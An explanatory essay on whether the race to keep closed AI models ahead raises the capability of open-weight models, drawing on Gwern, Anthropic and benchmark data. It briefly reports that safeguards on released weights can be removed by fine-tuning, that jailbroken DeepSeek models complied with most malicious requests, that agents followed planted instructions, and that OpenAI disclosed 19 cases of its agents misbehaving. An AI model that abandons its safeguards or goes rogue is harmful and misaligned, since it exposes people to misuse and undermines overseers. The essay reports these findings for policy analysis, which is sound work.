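# Whether racing to stay ahead raises the capability level that open AI models later reach

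## What frontier and open-weight models are and what is in dispute

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Most are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on machines it controls and people can use it only through the developer's products or programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model as files that anyone can download, run and modify. For several years the best open-weight models have been some months behind the best closed ones, and since 2025 most of the strongest open-weight models have come from China.

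Some AI developers and policymakers argue that safety depends on keeping closed frontier models ahead of open and Chinese ones. Critics object that staying ahead means building ever stronger models, which followers then match, so the strategy raises the capability of the AI that anyone can download. To judge this objection, a reader needs to know how developers make a model and what they share when they publish it.

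### From training to weights

Frontier and open-weight models are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish. Training adjusts the weights, usually in three stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers trillions of words of text and computer code, cuts them into short pieces (tokens), and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these corrections, the network can continue almost any text, which requires it to have learned a good deal of chemistry,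 law and programming. It is not yet much use as an assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions.

The developer next trains the model on examples, using the same procedure on requests paired with good answers. People write some of the answers, and stronger models generate others. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. At this stage the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

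In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This does not require example answers. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much of the recent progress in mathematics, software and long, multi-step tasks has come from this stage.

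Training a model takes an enormous amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The result of training is a file that can fit on an ordinary hard drive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights, which take up about three terabytes at one byte per weight. Running a model of that size still takes an expensive server, but anyone who has the file can skip the training.

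### What publishing the weights changes

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, which can log requests, block some of them, suspend accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these controls. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Moonshot deleted that page, every copy already downloaded would still work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the phrase "no undo button" for this irreversibility, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as a defining feature of open release.

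Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. A model learns to refuse requests for help with, say, a cyberattack mostly in the two later stages of training, but the knowledge it gained in pretraining is still in the weights. Someone who has the weights can weaken these refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, using a tiny fraction of the original computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes deliberate retraining for harm among its priorities, as a test that developers should run before release. People already retrain released models in this way. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models altered to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

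Before releasing a model, a developer can take precautions, chiefly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less to uncover later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before it released the model's weights. Moonshot says this made the model less skilled at hacking. Such filtering seems more robust than trained refusals, but the technical protections for open-weight models remain immature, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update. *Beyond the Binary* reports that, as of February 2026, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautions that this does not prove they are safe.

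A model can be open-weight without being open source. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the whole process. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download these models therefore lack full instructions for making them. Many releases also carry licence conditions. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Such terms do little to restrain anyone except businesses that worry about lawsuits, and Lambert notes that many have never been tested in court.

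Lambert, who builds open models himself, lists several motives for publishing them: scientific progress, a wish to prevent a small group from controlling AI, an older belief in users' freedom, and commercial interest, since a company may gain when a product that complements its own becomes cheap. These benefits are real, but a person can accept all of them and still worry about how capable the published models become.

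### The developers at the end of 2026

The leading closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), and Google (Gemini). In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Raschka (2026) used that index to rank open models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro led them with 337, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

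The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. They include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, every entry for 2023 is from the American company Meta or the French company Mistral, while every entry for 2026 is from Z.ai or Moonshot. Usage has also shifted toward Chinese models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many different models. Mozilla found that eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

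Open models and Chinese models are overlapping but distinct categories, though much of the policy debate treats them as one. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, though Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. American companies also release open models. Amazon released Ergo with open weights on December 1, 2026, and Amazon's comparison table includes open models from Meta and NVIDIA (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed but have published the weights of weaker ones.

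The distinction matters because a lead over China concerns which country's companies and government have the strongest systems, while a lead over open models concerns what anyone with a server can run. Qwen4-Max directly affects the lead over China but hardly affects the lead over open models. An American open model can raise the capability that is freely available just as surely as a Chinese one.

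### Lead and level

Three quantities recur in the dispute. The time lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given level of capability. By Raschka's count, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became available with the same score. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same date. The open level is the capability of the best open-weight model on a given date.

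The first two measure the leader's position relative to its followers, while the open level is absolute. Two dates from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, show that a leader can do well on the relative measures while the open level rises.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 150.0 | Qwen3-235B: 145.8 | 4.2 |
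| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 | 7.8 |

Over these eight months the gap nearly doubled, which is a success if only the lead matters. The open level also rose by almost six points, and by April anyone could download a model that scored above GPT-5, the best closed model of the previous August. The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

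Whether the gap appears closed or very large also depends on the test. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly outscores Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, 77.9 to 75.2. In the same comparison, the best open model on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks is Ergo, which scores 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scores 72.6. Such measurements cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private ones.

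People agree that the open level has risen. They dispute whether the effort to stay ahead has raised it above what it would otherwise have been, and if so, whether that is a reason against the effort. The table cannot be used to settle the first question, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the leaders had gone more slowly. A leader's progress can reach its followers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update, improvements in closed systems often inform open research, and closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open models. How much the open level depends on this exchange is an empirical question. The second question is separate, because someone could accept that racing raises the open level and still favour it, on the ground that the benefits of the lead outweigh that effect.

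There are three positions in this dispute. According to the ratchet objection, staying ahead raises the level that open models reach, because followers later match each advance and nobody can recall released weights. Defenders of the lead argue that dangerous capabilities will spread eventually anyway, and that the world is safer if careful developers have them first and can use the time to prepare. The third view is that open developers would have reached roughly the present level through their own work, so the leaders' pace makes little difference to how capable open models are.

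## The objection that staying ahead raises what becomes freely available

According to the ratchet objection, each advance that followers match and publish leaves the leader needing a stronger model still, so the open level keeps rising. The argument is strongest as a chain of four claims:

1. The wish to stay ahead produces frontier progress that would otherwise not happen, or would happen later.
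2. That progress raises what followers can build.
3. Followers publish the weights of what they build.
4. The higher open level does harm that the benefits of the lead do not offset.

If any one of these is false, the objection fails. They can also be true to different degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that the wish to stay ahead has advanced the frontier by a year, and that half of this gain passes to followers. Open models would then reach a given capability level six months sooner, and the dispute would be about whether the lead is worth that.

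### What evidence bears on each claim

A critic who argues that the wish to stay ahead speeds up the frontier has to separate that wish from the leaders' other motives. Washington did adopt the aim, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials came to believe that the United States had to stop China from building human-level AI first. But companies also want customers, and they compete with one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of race rhetoric who holds that the real race is between mostly American companies. If so, giving up the goal of beating China might slow them very little. Open-weight developers exert commercial pressure too. According to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, Anthropic and OpenAI must move fast to stay slightly ahead of companies that give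 their models away.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much competition could speed up AI development. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months. Gan assumes the 18-month figure and sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces it. The result therefore indicates how large the effect would be if competition explains the speed.

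In the same model, if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. Fast copying therefore weakens a leader's reason to race, which is a problem for the objection because it requires both fast copying and racing. Gan adds that real releases fall short of full, immediate publication, since they come late and companies keep some research private. If The Economist is right, leaders have so far responded to copying by speeding up.

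The usual example in discussions of whether followers benefit is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release still helped competitors, because it showed that the approach worked at scale. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson conclude that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind". But DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea when o1 came out, since R1 followed so soon.

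Arbel and Tokson also give the best counterexamples to their own view. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. They attribute this to industrial capacity, capital and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. AI techniques, they argue, spread more easily through papers, programming interfaces and hiring. AI seems to be a mixed case, because applying a technique at the frontier still takes a lot of compute.

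Followers publish weights for their own reasons, which could change. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving away Kimi K3 lets Moonshot spread the model far beyond its own computing infrastructure. Moonshot also needs the Chinese government's tolerance. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, infers from the K3 release that the government watches the risks closely, does not yet find them meaningful, and would act if it did. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. A few such decisions would not stop the leaders' progress from raising the level of open models, because that level depends on the best model anyone publishes.

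The claim about harm is the hardest to test, since nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of open models on a wide scale. A smaller example is an October 2026 experiment, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders had found these flaws first but were still exposed because fixes take time to reach users, and that delay makes a lead in finding flaws less useful.

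### How it differs from objections about carelessness and waste

Many critics of racing argue instead that it makes developers careless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rest much of their case on the assumption that a racer gives up some safety for speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could end in a rival's victory, war, or humans losing control of AI, and they trace the loss of control to a race to the bottom on safety.

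*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence about companies. If companies do behave this way, the result is partly an argument for a comfortable lead, since the leader would feel less pressure to neglect safety.

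The ratchet objection applies even to a leader that takes every precaution. A company could test each model flawlessly and still show the developers behind it what is possible, and they could then publish their own models. This makes the objection harder for a safety-minded developer to answer than one about carelessness. Rules that prevented carelessness would not solve the problem unless they also slowed the leader or kept its techniques from spreading.

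Another complaint is that racing wastes money. Arbel and Tokson caution against "over-investment in an expropriable benefit", meaning too much spending on an advantage that others can take. Investors bear most of that loss, and someone who thinks a few months of safety are worth the money can accept it. If the ratchet objection is right, racing also harms people who never chose to race.

### Critics, campaigners and a leader who grant parts of it

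Abiri (2025), a law professor, comes close to making the full argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri argues that leads do not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and that racing without rules eventually "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands". These figures come from an unusually close period. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025. Abiri is also criticizing deregulation, so much of the criticism would not apply to a careful leader under strict rules.

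*America First*, an August 2026 essay, uses the objection to propose slowing American AI companies. If Chinese developers advance mainly by learning from American models, this might slow everyone without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and says it is not well grounded empirically. The executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has similarly argued in a personal capacity that if the United States paused, its competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights. Bauschard (2026), another critic of race rhetoric, argues in *The Race to What?* that the race could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, but agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues.

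Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends staying ahead but concedes part of the objection's premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a responsible company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, and can do so more forcefully when it is in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This concession carries more weight than it would from a critic because it counts against his own company's strategy. It is still limited, since Amodei gives no estimate of the effect, does not mention open-weight developers in the passage, and believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall.

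### Gwern's argument that racing creates the race

An influential early version of this objection dates from November 2024. A US congressional commission had just recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at every intellectual task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission's 793-page report offered no evidence for one commissioner's statement that China was racing towards AGI. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, responded with a comment that Lovely added to the article.

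Gwern relied on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. In Gwern's summary, Chinese science rewards incremental work and avoids bold leaps, but excels at follow-up work once it has a clear target. Nobody there would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic support from the very top, and they felt no need to, because China could let the Americans go first, catch up a few years later and produce the results more cheaply.

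On this view, an American sprint would give China the target it lacks by proving that AGI is possible, revealing a good deal about how to build it, and giving Beijing an urgent reason to try. The United States would have a lead of a year or two at most. Gwern asks whether it would use that time to sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until the rival systems arrived. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders carried on after learning that Germany and Japan had no serious rival programme, which ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he also asks why racers expect governments to carry out their exit plan rather than settle for an easier stopgap.

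The comment is about rival states, not open weights. It supports the claims that racing produces extra progress and that followers benefit from that progress, and it casts doubt on the value of a temporary lead.

The account of China in Gwern's comment is open to challenge. When Larks (2024) reposted the comment on a forum in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, a reader objected that Gwern had distorted Hsu's report. In the transcript, Hsu describes national plans to build data centres and chips and to keep up with AI. Hsu then clarified that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier, including in AGI. China had also published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, though Lovely reads its targets as ordinary industrial ambition.

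Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the argument relies too much on this label, given that DeepSeek's founder has said he believes in superintelligence. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who had argued against starting an AGI race, maintains in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that Americans alone stoked the race and others joined later. The order of events fits his account, but it would also fit if Chinese companies simply saw a promising business. If China always meant to stay near the frontier, American racing did not create that ambition, though it may have supplied the techniques.

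### How Gwern's predictions turned out

In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern gave fuller reasons to expect China to trail. He wrote that its advanced chips were scattered in small groups rather than concentrated in single large data centres. Developers borrowed from and refined existing models, customers were few, and founders whose companies failed could be personally liable for investors' losses. He concluded that Chinese AI would always be "just 6 months behind". He did not hold this view very strongly, and he offered three questions tied to specific dates that readers could use to check it.

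Six months later, in May 2025, everyone was rushing to imitate a result that had arguably come from China. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, and Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. R1 followed o1, as a fast follower's model would, but Gwern had not expected Americans to be imitating a Chinese laboratory so soon.

Twelve months later, the best AI data centre was almost certainly not in mainland China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This fits Gwern's picture of a country short of concentrated compute, though it does not identify the best data centre.

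Eighteen months later, in May 2026, no Chinese model was so "substantially, undeniably better" that people used it for the hardest tasks. That month Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, but it generally scored below Claude Fable 5 even on Moonshot's own benchmarks. The question was also easy for Gwern to get right, because the answer would still have been no if Chinese models had drawn level.

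Chinese models still trailed the best American models in December 2026. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, was in twelfth place with a score of 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, adding harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions.

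Gwern's "6 months" has held up well as a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, while the 17-benchmark analysis found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Gwern's claim about originality has held up less well. *America First* notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to American models. Lovely has conceded that part of Gwern's comment aged badly after DeepSeek's success, but maintains that DeepSeek's models did not advance the absolute frontier.

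Gwern was mostly right that China would trail. But China's lag is weak evidence for the ratchet, because a country with far less compute would probably trail even if it copied nothing.

### How much slower followers would be alone

It is unclear how fast followers would advance without a leader to learn from. Simeon Campos, the founder of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, has guessed that Chinese developers would be at least twice as slow, and probably slower still, if they had no American techniques to copy and had to push the frontier themselves. He reasoned that working out which path others took is easier than finding one among all the ideas that might work. He had no calculation behind the guess and invited other people's estimates. One person replied that Chinese developers were already pushing the frontier and would probably not have been far behind even without Meta's open Llama models.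 Campos's figure also assumes a complete loss of access to American techniques, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen if the leaders slowed down.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the same idea into an equation:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap between them. A faster leader widens the gap, which increases diffusion and so raises the follower's level. If δ is zero, the leader's pace does not affect the follower's level and the ratchet objection fails.

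In Gan's main example, δ is about 0.11, and diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan gets these numbers by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, then solving for the values that fit. Catching up takes longer than the original six-month lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Assuming a shorter catch-up time would imply more independent research and less diffusion, so the 81 percent is not evidence that followers depend on leaders. *America First* proposes measuring this dependence directly, by estimating how much of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

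## The case for keeping a lead over open and Chinese developers

Defenders of the lead mostly agree that followers learn from leaders. They conclude that the United States should make this learning harder, so that careful developers can stay in front without relying on speed alone. The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, the American government tightens chip export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the government has to choose soon, because AI is starting to speed up AI development.

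The paper is mainly about the Chinese Communist Party. It adds that open weights make the problem worse, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a capable model once a Chinese developer has published it. Others share Anthropic's concern. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on national security, describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat and notes that at least seven Chinese developers now release formidable systems with open weights.

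Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, give several reasons for wanting a lead. Some of these reasons apply to open models much better than others do.

### Time to be careful

Amodei put this argument most concretely in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after DeepSeek released R1. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, it would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate everyone else. He called the plan his best guess and acknowledged that it might be futile.

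Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by four months on average, and Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. A leader that stopped for six months would lose a four-month lead if its followers kept up their pace, so this argument supports a much longer lead than the present one.

Companies also have to use the time a lead gives them to work on safety. An American company that slows down by itself falls behind other American companies, whatever China does. Amodei favors legislation because one law can bind every company in the West, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that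 could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Without such a law, American companies would have little reason to use a longer lead over China for safety work.

Amodei suggested another use for the time in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. He argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least temporarily. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then be able to make their lead last. That would mean using the time to move faster, so the same months could not also be used for caution.

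### Who sets the rules

Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. Repressive governments have always needed people to watch citizens and enforce their orders, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic's paper cites China's existing use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang. Amodei also argues in his June essay that a nation even three years behind in AI could be at a military disadvantage like that of an army with medieval swords facing Marines from the Second World War.

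Someone who finds this convincing may want the lead even if it raises the level that open models reach. But the argument has little to do with open models as such, because a person who downloads a model need not follow the norms of the country that produced it. Speaking largely about business, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the availability of weights was mostly a red herring and that R1 mattered mainly because a Chinese company had made a strong model. He added that he would not want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or open release.

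Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. The two governments launched a dialogue on AI the month the paper came out, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The United States did not have a lead of 12 to 24 months at the time. Starting talks is much easier than agreeing on limits, so Anthropic may still be right about what a larger lead would achieve. But a country that is far behind has an obvious reason to distrust limits that would keep it there.

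### The trouble with a close race

Anthropic argues that developers who are nearly level feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments then hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He called that argument "absolutely correct", but it would no longer apply if the United States had a comfortable lead. The race experiment described earlier offers a little support, since the participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

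It is less clear that a lead over China would relieve the pressure that companies feel. Even in Anthropic's preferred version of 2028, a few American companies share the frontier, and they would presumably still compete for customers. It is also doubtful that a lead would weaken opposition to regulation. The United States was already ahead when opponents used the argument that Amodei described, and nobody has said how large the lead would have to be before they stopped using it.

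### Whether slowing down would hand over the frontier

Defenders' most direct argument against slowing down is that less careful developers would carry on. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

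The risk that a less careful developer would take over is a reason not to slow down only if such a developer is in a position to do so. If only one American company slows down, other American companies are next in line. Chinese developers would take the lead only if all the American companies slowed down for long enough.

How soon Chinese developers would take the lead if America slowed depends on how much they rely on American developers. Anthropic says they have stayed close through talent, American chips obtained despite export controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, they would take longer to overtake a slower America, but the ratchet objection, that racing raises the level open models later reach, would also be stronger. The reverse holds if they depend very little on American developers. Defenders of keeping the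 lead therefore can't argue at full strength both that Chinese developers depend on American models and that they would quickly take the lead if America slowed.

### How careful the followers are

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some labs may have run tests that they did not publish.

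*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary on Chinese safety institutions, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in the rest of the world too. It describes a significant step forward in the summer of 2025, when the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. But it concludes that China's safety work is far less mature than America's.

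Anthropic also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, of how easily people can get round a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model does not refuse them. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. In a separate test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

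A difference that large is hard to explain away, but the comparison was not perfectly even. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights, without any protections a company might add around them. CAISI could not ordinarily do the same with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so those two may have had some extra protection. The US government also had a message to promote. In the announcement, the commerce secretary said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

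Later models have not closed the gap. *Security Stress Test* found that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but that attackers with little skill could get past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. In tests in mid-2026, the British and American governments found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

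Further training can remove the refusals of any open model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, so these tests are better evidence of how the developer behaves than of how dangerous the model is. The most important decision is whether to publish the weights at all.

### Evidence that complicates the contrast

Moonshot deliberately gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability by removing cyberattack material from its training, which is the best evidence against the view that trailing developers are careless. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot was unusually frank for a launch announcement about how it measured and reduced the model's skill at writing working exploits. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the step to growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

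Constantin reports that the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. Moonshot therefore held back only some of the new capability and published a model that was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

The filtering may also be easier to undo than it sounds. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot may have filtered only the later stages, in which case the model would keep whatever it learned about attacks in pretraining. Someone with the weights could then try to restore the missing skill with further training.

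This example weakens the claim that Chinese developers do not care about misuse. It does not help answer the ratchet objection, because the follower took precautions and still raised the capability level of open models.

Other Chinese institutions took steps on AI safety in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. In February, a think tank under China's industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These are signs of attention, but it is too early to tell how much they change what companies release.

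American developers are not uniformly careful. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that "these frameworks have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports a comparison of models from 15 developers in which only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards. Google was also among the developers covered, so the results did not divide neatly by country.

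OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases show that a leading developer does not fully control its systems, but also that it reports its failures, which many Chinese labs apparently do not do, judging by the count of 3 in 13. Neither the number of incidents nor the number of disclosures is a straightforward measure of care, because a developer that reported nothing would look better on the first and worse on the second.

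My reading of this would be too neat if it were "America careful, China careless".

The evidence suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI put more work into preventing misuse than the leading Chinese developers do, with other American companies somewhere in between.

### Holding followers back instead of speeding up

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can keep its lead either by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. He thought some acceleration would be necessary, but acknowledged that speeding up more leaves less time to be careful. He found export controls appealing because they widen the gap without taking away that time.

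The defence's best answer to the ratchet objection is that restricting chips or blocking distillation would lengthen the lead even if the leader went no faster. In Gan's equation, restricting chips reduces the follower's own research, and blocking distillation reduces the diffusion of knowledge from the leader. Anthropic proposes both, through action against chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, penalties for distillation, and help for American companies to detect it. In its preferred future, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

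As a rough illustration, suppose that these measures lengthened open models' lag behind the frontier from 4 months to 18, and that racing brought the frontier forward by 12 months. The measures alone would make open models reach a given level 14 months later. Racing would cancel 12 of those months, leaving a delay of 2 months compared with having neither policy.

The answer depends on the export controls working, which some analysts doubt. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding such efficiencies itself takes a lot of compute. Amodei's January 2025 essay adds a reason to expect the controls to matter more over time. He argued that R1 was cheap to produce because reinforcement learning for reasoning was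 new and a small amount of spending brought large gains, and that fewer developers would be able to keep up as spending on it grew.

The controls would also have to hold back open developers, who only partly overlap with Chinese ones. Amazon's open-weight Ergo is not far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and export controls do not limit Amazon's supply of chips. If Chinese developers fell 18 months behind, American companies could release the most capable open models instead, and open models would then lag the frontier by much less than Chinese models do. None of Anthropic's three policy proposals would restrict American open-weight releases.

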